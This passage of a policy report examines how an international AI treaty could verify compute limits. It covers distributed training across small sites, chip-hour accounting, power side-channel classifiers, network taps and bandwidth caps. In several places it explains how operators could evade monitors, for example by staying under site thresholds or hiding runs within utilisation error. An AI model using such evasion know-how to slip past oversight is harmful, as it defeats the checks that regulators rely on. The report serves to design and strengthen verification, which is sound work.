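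| Staff | Builders and technicians at one guarded site | Technicians who travel among hundreds of sites |
| Chips | The same number either way | The same number either way |

A satellite image can show a large building with rows of cooling units, and grid records can show how much power it uses. But neither shows whether it contains AI chips, because ordinary data centers, factories and cryptocurrency mines can look similar. Analysts would use such signs to choose which buildings to inspect.

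Inspectors can also look for the absence of things they would expect to find, such as enough data center capacity to run the chips a buyer has bought. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer in the Supermicro case, reportedly a company in Bangkok, lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of capacity that its servers would have needed. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays the claim from Bloomberg, adds that all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers running. The 100-megawatt figure is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates the purchases at about 80,000 chips, which works out to 1.25 kilowatts each. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans to grow are no cause for suspicion and that buyers often use servers as collateral to pay for data center space. That may be true of an ordinary customer, but under a treaty the operator would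 have to say where the chips were running, and inspectors could check its answer against the site's electricity meter.

Monitoring a data center's power use is cheap and hard to defeat with replica chips. An operator who moves 10,000 chips out of a declared data center must either explain a 14-megawatt drop in the building's power use or waste that much electricity on something else.

### Training on many small sites

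The table's right-hand column used to be mostly hypothetical. Chips that train a large model together normally exchange results after every step over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more. Home internet connections are thousands of times slower.

Newer methods need far less communication. In DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication training", each site holds a copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps on its own share of the text. Each site then sends only the overall change in its weights. The sites average their changes and continue training from the result.

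Compression reduces the traffic further. If each change takes two bytes, a full update to a model with 160 billion weights is 320 gigabytes and would take about seven hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Compressing the update by a factor of 150 cuts this to about three minutes, and the chips can keep working during the transfer.

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated how far someone could get this way to test a draft treaty by his MIRI colleagues, and found a weakness in it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

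His simulated developer stays at or below 16 H100-equivalents per site and has an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second. The authorities are actively looking for it. It has 740 days, which Rahman derives from a model of when a long training run stops being worthwhile. If technology and budgets grow quickly, a project that starts later with better chips will overtake one that is already running. The longest sensible run is

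T = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending).

At recent growth rates, this comes to about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a treaty, yearly growth would be 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending. As continuous rates, these add up to about 0.49 a year, which lengthens the time to two years.

The simulator then subtracts the losses from working apart:

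useful FLOP = FLOP performed × efficiency

The efficiency is the product of factors for the long gaps between exchanges, compression, averaging many separate copies and, in some set-ups, splitting one model across several sites. Averaging usually lowers efficiency the most, and its factor ranges from 0.90 to 0.15. A further adjustment accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on much more text than is ideal. The result is worse than a model of ideal size trained with the same number of FLOP.

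| FLOP reached | Where the figure comes from | Sites | Cost of hardware | FLOP for an equally good model trained efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's model Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | California's law SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

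In the first row, the two sites have 32 H100s in total. Each chip can do about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, twice the usual rate. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 740 days, of which about 1.3 × 10^24 is useful at an efficiency of 0.80. Splitting a run between two sites doesn't require a sophisticated method, and MIRI's limit of 16 chips leaves little margin when the developer has two years.

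The last row is much less alarming. That training run would require about 75,000 H100s, while fewer than 4,000 in a single data center could perform 10^26 FLOP in the same time. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model about as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. Better algorithms would make it more capable than GPT-4. Still, Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can match current frontier models seems too strong given his own figures.

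His results also go well beyond what anyone has published. The largest run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the lowest threshold in the table. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to up to 250 times that number. He considers it a robust finding that developers could cross existing thresholds, but he considers the exact values above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training text. On the other hand, Covenant-72B compressed its updates far more than Rahman had expected, so he revised the simulator in the developer's favour.

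The small-scale results deserve more confidence than the large-scale ones because they require only modest extrapolation. Chips hidden in dozens of unremarkable rooms are a realistic threat to a treaty with a threshold of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

### Finding the small sites

In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a change to the treaty's definition and three ways to find evaders. The draft treaty already prohibited networks of small sites, but inspectors who found one site might not have been able to prove it belonged to a network.

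MIRI's new definition would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI added this limit because a site with 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips has slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so it can hold a much larger model. Ordinary research workstations would remain well below the limit. Rahman calculates that with the limit, a model of the same quality would require about five times as many sites, and a 10^25 FLOP model would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI earlier summarized his work as showing that the cost would nearly double, but the later, more detailed figure is probably better.

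#### Consolidating the chips

When the treaty begins, its members would find as many existing AI chips as possible and start tracking them. Later tracking depends on how thorough this first search is. The 34-site run in Rahman's table needs 544 chips, which is less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China. The uncertainty range of that estimate spans more than a million chips. A registry that covers 99% of the world's AI chips would still miss far more than 544.

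The run at 10^26 FLOP needs over a hundred times as many chips, and inspectors with a good registry might well notice they were missing. So consolidation is much better at preventing large hidden projects than small ones. A government that expects to sign a treaty could also set chips aside beforehand. Inspectors would have to trace those chips through the old sales records that the draft treaty has them collect.

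#### Whistleblowers

Every extra site needs people to rent rooms, install servers and replace broken parts. Suppose one technician can look after five sites, and each technician has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project. A project with 4,706 sites would need about 940 technicians, and there would be a 99% chance that at least one reports it. With 34 sites, it would need seven technicians and the chance would be about 3%.

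These figures assume that the technicians decide independently and understand what they are working on. A reward could raise the chance that each one reports. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training, modelled on that of the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. But a technician in a secret state programme may risk prison by reporting, and a foreign reward is of little use to someone who can't leave the country.

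#### Challenge inspections

Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China could demand challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places a party finds suspicious. Finding a single site could expose the rest if inspectors recover records of what it was connected to. Rahman recommends that inspectors visit suspected sites at the same time, because training that uses newer methods can continue after losing a few sites.

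Inspectors still need a reason to choose a particular building among millions. Internet traffic probably won't provide one, since most of it is encrypted and the volume per site would be below that of an average American household. Purchase records are more promising, because a private company that spends $441 million on servers leaves invoices, bank transfers and customs forms. Money-laundering investigators already know how to find payments split up to avoid attention.

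Rahman rates the main measures separately against private developers and states:

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the pattern is convincing. A company has to buy chips from someone, pay staff who are free to talk, and obey a local court, whereas a state can buy through its own agencies and classify the project. MIRI thinks the measures together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That seems right for a private network of thousands of sites, but it is too optimistic for a state that needs only a few hundred chips. Most of these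 measures would not detect a project that small, and the state could have set the chips aside before anyone began to count.

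## Detecting prohibited training on declared chips

An operator that trains a prohibited model on declared chips doesn't need a secret building, a hidden power supply or smuggled hardware. But the verifier knows where those chips are, so it can put meters and other devices next to them. To rule out misuse, the verifier has to establish that the declared work took place and that it used nearly all of the chips' time. It needs both findings because an operator could declare one training run truthfully and leave out another, or fill its records with work that never happened.

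In the framework by Baker and colleagues, part 2.A covers accounting for how the chips' time is used, and part 1.A covers checks on the declared work itself.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier has already counted the chips. It then proceeds like this:

1. Meters on the servers' power supplies record how long the chips are active, in chip-hours.
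2. The operator declares the jobs it ran.
3. The verifier checks that the jobs took place and calculates how many operations they needed.
4. The verifier estimates how many chip-hours those operations should have taken and compares the result with the meters.

If many chip-hours remain unexplained, the operator may have used them for something it didn't declare.

The last step is difficult because a chip's speed depends on its work. Baker and colleagues offer three ways to do it: assume that the operator ran its jobs efficiently, infer the number of operations from power use, or match the chips' physical signals to the declared jobs. Assuming efficiency is the simplest, and the formula is:

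chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a data center has 100,000 H100s that all run for 30 days, or 720 hours. That is 7.2 × 10^7 chip-hours. The operator declares 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training, and the verifier confirms it. An H100's peak is about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so at 40% utilisation the declared work explains

9 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4) = 6.25 × 10^7 chip-hours.

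About 13% of the chip-hours are unaccounted for, enough for another 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But if utilisation was only 35%, the same work would account for 99% of the chip-hours, leaving almost nothing to investigate.

| Utilisation the verifier assumes | Chip-hours explained | Share of the total | FLOP that would fit in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.3 × 10^7 | 116% | None |
| 35% | 7.1 × 10^7 | 99% | 7 × 10^23 |
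| 40% | 6.3 × 10^7 | 87% | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 5.6 × 10^7 | 77% | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10^7 | 69% | 4.0 × 10^25 |

The operator's declaration and the meter readings are the same in every row. Only the verifier's assumption changes, and it can be too high or too low. If an honest team achieves 35% and the verifier assumes 40%, the verifier will suspect the team of hiding a run larger than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the team achieves 40% and the verifier assumes 35%, the team could secretly do a run that large and still account for nearly all its hours.

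On these chips, each percentage point of utilisation equals 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in that month, the verifier would have to know the utilisation to within about four points. Ruling out a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would require accuracy to within 0.4 points, which seems unrealistic. If a four-point error lasted all year, about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP could go undetected.

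Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier use a high estimate of how efficiently an operator uses its chips, so that the operator can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than expected. They note that training runs commonly achieve around 50% utilization. But if the verifier assumed 50%, an honest operator that achieved only 35% would be unable to explain almost a third of its chip-hours. They suggest basing the estimate on what similar jobs have achieved in practice, and helping inefficient operators to improve. Such help would mean giving technical assistance to a rival, which may be politically difficult even though the rival's gains would be limited.

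The formula also depends on the chip's true peak rate, which a chip designer in the operator's country might understate. The verifier can test the chip against others whose speed it knows, or cut open a sample and examine the circuits.

### Estimating operations from power

A verifier can avoid guessing the utilisation by measuring how much energy the chips use:

operations performed = power × time × operations per joule

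If a chip draws 600 watts and does 6 × 10^11 operations per joule, it does 3.6 × 10^14 operations a second, or 36% of an H100's peak. The verifier adds up the operations over the month and compares the total with the declared work.

Training complicates the comparison because chips often do the same calculation twice. Recomputing an intermediate result can be quicker than storing it and fetching it again. The verifier therefore has to allow for repetition:

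operations explained = declared operations × (operations performed ÷ operations without repeats)

Suppose repetition adds 20% to the work in the example. The chips then perform 1.08 × 10^26 operations to do 9 × 10^25 FLOP of declared training. A verifier that didn't account for repetition would be unable to explain 1.8 × 10^25 of those operations. An agreement could cap repetition, but banning it would make training much less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference normally involves no repetition.

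The number of operations per joule is also uncertain because it varies with numerical precision, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might model these effects accurately for a given type of work. But the same reading could fit one amount of training or a different amount of inference, so the operator would have to produce the results of one or the other.

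Meter placement involves a similar trade-off. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but their readings include the power used for cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Measuring each chip is more accurate but could require the operator to alter thousands of servers. One sensor per rack would be a compromise, with larger errors than measuring each chip.

### Recognising training from its power signature

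Power readings show both the total energy a chip uses and how its power use changes over time. During training, chips repeat the same cycle of calculations, data exchanges and weight updates, and their power use varies with each stage. A verifier could count a chip-hour as explained only if its power pattern matches that of a declared job the verifier has checked.

Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current to one Nvidia H200 to identify what kind of work it was doing. He used a Rogowski probe, a loop around a cable that senses changes in current, and recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. His classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications,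 was 0.955 when averaged equally over the three classes. Training was particularly easy to recognise because of the weight update. For a single chip, these results make the 2025 judgement of Harack, Trager and colleagues look out of date. They wrote in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even detailed power data could not reliably reveal what kind of work a data center was doing.

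A classifier with 97% accuracy can guide inspectors, but it isn't accurate enough to prove a violation. If the same error rate held across 100,000 chips, the classifier would mislabel about 3,000 of them at any moment. A run of 10^25 FLOP in a month needs around 9,600 H100s, so it should stand out if the normal number of errors is stable. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs fewer than 1,000 and might not. Errors could also cluster, because a classifier that mislabels an unusual inference program may do so on every chip that runs it.

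Training is harder to detect when the operator tries to disguise it. Gargiulo recorded another 680 traces to test four kinds of disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) comes closer to what a verifier would do. It compares an H200's measured current with its declared workload, and its recordings include episodes of training hidden within work declared as serving users.

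*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings that chips report about themselves. Its data include more than 100 hours of records from 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised as inference or non-AI work), 40 inference workloads and 19 others. It cites WAVE, a method by Xu and colleagues that identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy but has an overhead of 1,200–5,300%. At that overhead, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, so WAVE could be used only for spot checks. Telemetry without that overhead is much more practical, but an operator might falsify it. A probe on the power cable gives the verifier an independent reading.

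Large training runs may be detectable from outside the server hall. Thousands of chips that train one model work in step, so the building's power use rises and falls at a fairly regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts, and estimates what it would cost an operator to defeat it. The test data come from a mathematical model of a data center in which one large job runs alongside smaller ones. A real building may be noisier, so this is much weaker evidence than Gargiulo's measurements. But one meter would be far easier to install than 100,000 probes.

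A single meter would also reveal less. According to Harack and colleagues, someone who reads a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can, under certain conditions, extract data from the chip even if it has Confidential Computing. The signals in Gargiulo's recordings extend to about 20,000 cycles a second, so capturing all of them takes at least 40,000 readings a second. A probe that fast could leak secrets, so its readings should stay inside the data center and only the classifier's result should go to the verifier.

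Ansari warns that classification works only while training and inference look different, which may not last as companies put more computing power into inference and fine-tuning. Even a perfect classifier would label part of reinforcement learning as inference, because the model generates attempts at tasks by running inference.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Accounting for how chips are used is useless if the declared jobs are false. A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between them. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, repeats the training up to the next one on a machine it trusts, and compares the result with the checkpoint the operator saved.

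Checking a random sample of intervals reduces the compute needed. Suppose the 9 × 10^25 FLOP run has 1,000 intervals and the records for 5% of them are false. Sixty random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval and would require 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 5,200 H100s for a month. If the run were divided into 10,000 shorter intervals, 60 checks would need about 520 H100s for a month. But the operator would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, which would take up at least 20,000 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

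Repeating an interval shows that the declared code and data lead to the declared result. It doesn't prove that the operator trained the model that way, because someone might construct records that pass the test without doing the work. Baker and colleagues therefore add other checks:

- The operator starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, and the verifier can confirm that both were random.
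- The verifier tests whether each checkpoint remembers its most recent data especially well, as a model normally does.
- The verifier checks that the model improved at a plausible rate.

Choi and colleagues found experimental support for some of these checks in 2023, but testing has been limited and nobody has proved that the checks would stop a new kind of forgery. The random order also cannot be used with forms of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

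To account for hours spent on something else, an operator can exaggerate how much computation a genuine job took. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicated jobs and unnecessary calculations, though they think unnecessary calculations would be harder to detect. Use accounting helps by limiting how much spare computing power an operator could have used to forge its records.

Re-running a job requires the weights, code and training data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. To protect them, Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the operator supervises their use and controls what information leaves. No one appears to have built such a cluster for two rival states.

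#### Checking inference

Inference is easier to re-run than training because the verifier can sample individual questions and answers. A language model chooses each piece of text, called a token, partly at random. If the verifier knows the random numbers the model used, it can calculate whether the declared model would probably have chosen the same tokens.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method, tested on four models, to stop a thief from smuggling out a model's weights inside its answers. The same method shows whether the answers came from the declared model. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. In one example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

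Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is a problem for a busy service, because a verifier that checked a million items a day would wrongly flag about 100 of them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this by accumulating evidence across answers. The verifier chooses the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm, and that limit holds however long the checks continue. The method quickly detected tampering by a simulated attacker who did not know the random numbers. When the attacker knew them and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token, the method failed to detect some leaks within 250 answers.

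These error rates are for detecting leaks, so they don't show how often a verifier would catch prohibited training. But an operator that reports training as inference has to produce answers for the hours it spent training, and sampling can expose invented answers. The verifier still needs use accounting to tell whether the genuine answers required all the declared chips.

### Recording what crosses the network

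A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. It gives the verifier evidence recorded during the work, so the operator can't rely only on records written afterwards.

Taps between individual chips would capture the most information, but those links carry terabytes per second, and many use proprietary technology. Links between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to modify, but they reveal less about activity inside each server. According to Baker and colleagues, recording everything at these speeds would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to sample the data or process it immediately. If the chips encrypt their traffic, someone also has to supply the keys. Even with readable data, showing that a cluster ran only its declared code is still an unsolved problem.

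The traffic can include customers' questions, program code and model weights. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to check the traffic without showing it to the verifier:

1. A tap turns each block of traffic into a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint of the data without revealing it. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the original data, or a means of reproducing them, and lists what they were.
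3. The verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator brings the matching data into a sealed room in its own data center. Computers there confirm the match, repeat the declared work and check it against the rules.
5. The room releases only a result that both sides have agreed to disclose in advance.

The operator can't substitute innocent data later, because the hashes wouldn't match. Each side uses its own computer in the sealed room, and nothing leaves the room unless the two computers agree. The draft uses this arrangement because rival states are unlikely to trust the same chip. Researchers have hidden malicious functions in chips without adding circuits or changing the layout, and arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Optical splitters, which join strands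 of glass to copy a light signal, are much easier to inspect.

A mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a random hardware error. The draft recommends that states agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise a cheater could blame a malfunction, or a real malfunction could wreck the agreement.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that the companies Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototype taps. The prototypes show some progress on the hardware, but not that the complete system works. Installation within months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, is also still only a target in the draft.

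The approach suits inference sites best. Groups of a few hundred chips can do inference while keeping their heaviest traffic inside the group, so the tap has to monitor only a modest flow of questions, answers and files entering and leaving the group. For training, the monitored boundary might have to surround the entire cluster, or the taps would have to handle the enormous traffic within it. This limitation matters because a prohibited run would look most normal at a site that already has permission to train.

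### Evidence from the chips themselves

A chip could keep a record of the jobs it runs. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. For each job, that software could sign a certificate identifying the code, data and model. It could also keep a protected count of the certificates so that the operator couldn't delete one unnoticed. Confidential Computing could then let the verifier test the operator's model without seeing the weights or showing the operator the test.

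This would give the verifier the most direct view of the work, with no need to interpret power use or network traffic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also proposes simpler features, such as meters that count a chip's clock cycles. It suggests that large training runs could be recognisable from the number of chips, their steady high utilisation and how they communicate.

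Parts of this already exist. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and other chip designers have built or announced forms of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. Developers have also released a limited version of the certificates as open-source software.

None of this shows that the features could withstand a state that physically possesses the chips. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If the operator breaks a chip's security, the verifier could receive false certificates that look genuine. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others can be removed only by replacing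 the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. On-chip records are therefore useful as additional evidence, but an agreement between rival states shouldn't depend on them yet.

### The Oxford Martin scheme

A report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative combines several of these ideas. Simple, narrow-purpose hardware in the operator's network produces hashes of the traffic. Chips with Confidential Computing could also produce these hashes, and using both would give the verifier two independent records. When the verifier wants to check a job, the operator sends the encrypted data to a second data center, preferably in a neutral country, that both sides have inspected and guard together. That data center checks that the data match the hashes, runs the verifier's secret tests and releases only the results.

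The scheme differs from the working draft mainly in where the tests take place. A verifier would probably trust a neutral data center more than a sealed room in the operator's building. But the operator would have to send its secrets abroad, to a site that another state might seize. Both sides might want the power to erase the site's computers in an emergency. Military operators would probably prefer the sealed room, since it keeps their data at home.

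The network hardware wouldn't need the most advanced chips, and Harack and colleagues think developers might design and install it in as little as several months. They are more cautious about the whole scheme, writing that a serious effort could make it possible to verify rules on data center AI within a few years. They also acknowledge that no existing system fully achieves what they propose, and that a neutral data center faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Engineers have since built some of the components, but apparently nobody has shown the complete scheme working.

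### Letting chips run models but not train them

A verifier could also limit what the chips can do by dividing them into small groups, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group can then run a model for users, but the groups can't easily train a large model together.

This works because copies of a model exchange their weight changes after every step of ordinary training but exchange little during inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of changes is about 1.3 terabytes. A group of chips that sends and receives that much every ten seconds needs more than 250 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips doing inference needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second for its questions and answers, less than 1/100,000 as much.

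The two researchers tested the idea in a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher. They rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. They trained two fairly small language models and ran inference to generate text, images and video.

| Work on the two servers | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Answering text questions | About 10 kilobytes per second on average |
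| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| *Proposed limit* | *1 megabyte per second* |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |

Once the models had loaded, all inference stayed below the limit. Ordinary training exceeded it by a factor of at least 2,000. The ordinary run exchanged more than 10 terabytes, which would take nearly four months at one megabyte per second.

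The method is cheap, and it reveals how much data moves but not their content. But in this experiment the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable". An agreement between rivals would need separate hardware. Amodo has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with specialised network processors, but it would still need testing against people determined to defeat it.

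#### Training that communicates less

DiLoCo, a method that lets distant sites train a model together with few exchanges, is the main threat to detecting training from network traffic. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin set it to exchange updates every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still easy to distinguish from inference and set off the alarm.

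A hard limit would have a different effect from an alarm. At one megabyte per second, 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to transfer, so the limit would have delayed this small run without preventing it. Larger models have to exchange much more data. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a single uncompressed exchange would take more than two weeks, but the compression Rahman assumed in his simulations would cut that to about two and a half hours. His simulated developer had internet connections only about twelve times as fast as the proposed limit. The experiment therefore shows that the limit stops ordinary training and exposes a basic version of DiLoCo, but not that it would stop a well-funded developer using the best available methods.

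The size of each group matters too, because the limit has no effect on training within a group. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.2 H100-equivalents under the November export rule. At 40% utilisation, 72 B200s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. Groups of that size would be acceptable under a training cap of 10^26 FLOP, but each could exceed the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin left two other kinds of training, LoRA and reinforcement learning, for later work. LoRA trains only a small set of additional weights, so it has less to exchange. In the earlier example of a reinforcement learning run, generating the attempts took two-thirds of the computation, and chips set up only for inference could do that part. Those chips would need updated weights from time to time, and loading a model exceeds the bandwidth limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that every model should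 first pass through a server the verifier trusts. If slightly different versions of the same model kept arriving, the verifier would have good reason to ask where they came from.

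## Which failure matters more

A verifier has to divide a limited budget between checking how declared chips are used and searching for hidden ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* treats unauthorised training and unauthorised data centers as separate violations and doesn't rank them. Koopmanschap and Barten do rank them, arguing that finding hidden capacity determines whether verification succeeds and is the part most likely to fail as the training threshold falls. There is also a good case that misuse is the greater danger, though few people seem to make it.

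### The case for misuse

An operator with a large declared cluster already has the equipment and staff for a prohibited run, and needs only time on its own machines. If inspectors give a day's notice, the operator can save the half-trained model, load its usual inference software and resume training when they leave. A hidden building can't be removed that quickly. Continuous monitoring would remove much of the declared operator's advantage, which is one reason MIRI's draft treaty requires it at every declared cluster.

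Most large clusters would probably be declared, because they are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, which they equate to about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size typically has cooling towers on a building of only 2,000 square metres, which stands out because just 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. They cite a test in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is weak evidence, and nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

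If they are roughly right, a state's declared chips would far outnumber its hidden ones. A state with a million declared H100-equivalents and 10,000 hidden ones could double its prohibited computing power by misusing 1% of the declared chips.

### Who would know about each breach

Misuse also needs fewer kinds of accomplice. Baker and colleagues list some of the employees who would have information about each type of violation:

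| Employees | Declared work that is false or prohibited | Unreported work on declared chips | Hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers who do the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials and managers who order it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialists who defeat the monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers of the declared cluster | – | Yes | – |
| Construction, maintenance and security staff | – | – | Yes |
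| Suppliers of chips, power and equipment | – | – | Yes |
| Designers and installers of the cluster | – | – | Yes |
| Finance, purchasing and legal staff | – | – | Yes |

A hidden cluster involves seven kinds of employee, compared with three or four for misuse of declared compute. But many of the extra people would not understand what they were seeing. An electrician who connects a transformer at a hidden site may not know that anyone should have declared the site.

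Suppose 50 researchers and managers know about a prohibited run on declared chips, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 22%. A hidden site might need the same 50 people plus 300 builders, suppliers and clerks. If each of the additional 300 has only a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report rises to 42%. These figures are invented, and the gap would nearly vanish if the hidden site were a few racks that two engineers could install.

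Good monitoring hardware could make misuse harder to staff, because the operator might need hardware security researchers to defeat it. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. A verifier could identify most of the leading researchers and give them a safe way to report misuse. However, an operator whose secret run is small enough to pass as measurement error doesn't need to defeat the hardware.

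### The case for diversion

A verifier cannot check how chips are used without knowing where they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives this as a reason not to rely on remote checks, since the owner of a hidden chip could decline to update its firmware.

The draft treaty also provides a fallback for declared chips. If inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, the operator must switch it off. This doesn't work for hidden chips, because inspectors can't demand the shutdown of a cluster they haven't found.

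MIRI argues in its draft treaty that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Ten thousand hidden H100s can do the same training run whether the state has declared a million others or none. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace their owners. They use this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not as an estimate of its likely size.

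A cheater can also use a hidden cluster repeatedly. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting each prohibited run on declared chips, and a 60% chance of detecting a hidden site during construction plus another 2% during each run. For a single run, misusing declared chips is much safer for the cheater, with a 30% chance of detection against about 61%. By the third run the hidden site is slightly safer, and after twelve runs the chances of detection are about 99% for misuse and 69% for the hidden site. This assumes that the chance of detecting each run on declared chips is independent of earlier runs. An operator that has found a reliable way to fool the monitors could repeat it at little extra risk. AI chips also typically last only a few years, and replacements for a hidden cluster would have to be smuggled in.

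#### Better algorithms

Developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 four years from now. A hidden site training that model over one year would need about 7,900 H100s today, but fewer than 100 four years from now.

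Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. More efficient chips would also reduce a hidden site's electricity use. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for data centers. They doubt that inspectors could reliably detect all the sites that matter.

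*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared "dark compute" a critical challenge and examines whether states could put such compute under the sea. It is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a frontier model. A small site on land seems the more immediate problem.

#### Research in secret

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the strongest reason to worry about small sites. It considers how governments could verify a ban on research that makes AI more capable, and concludes that secret data centers are "the most difficult challenge". Inspectors who monitor declared chips can stop people from using new methods on those chips, but not from developing a method in a secret data center and training a model with it there.

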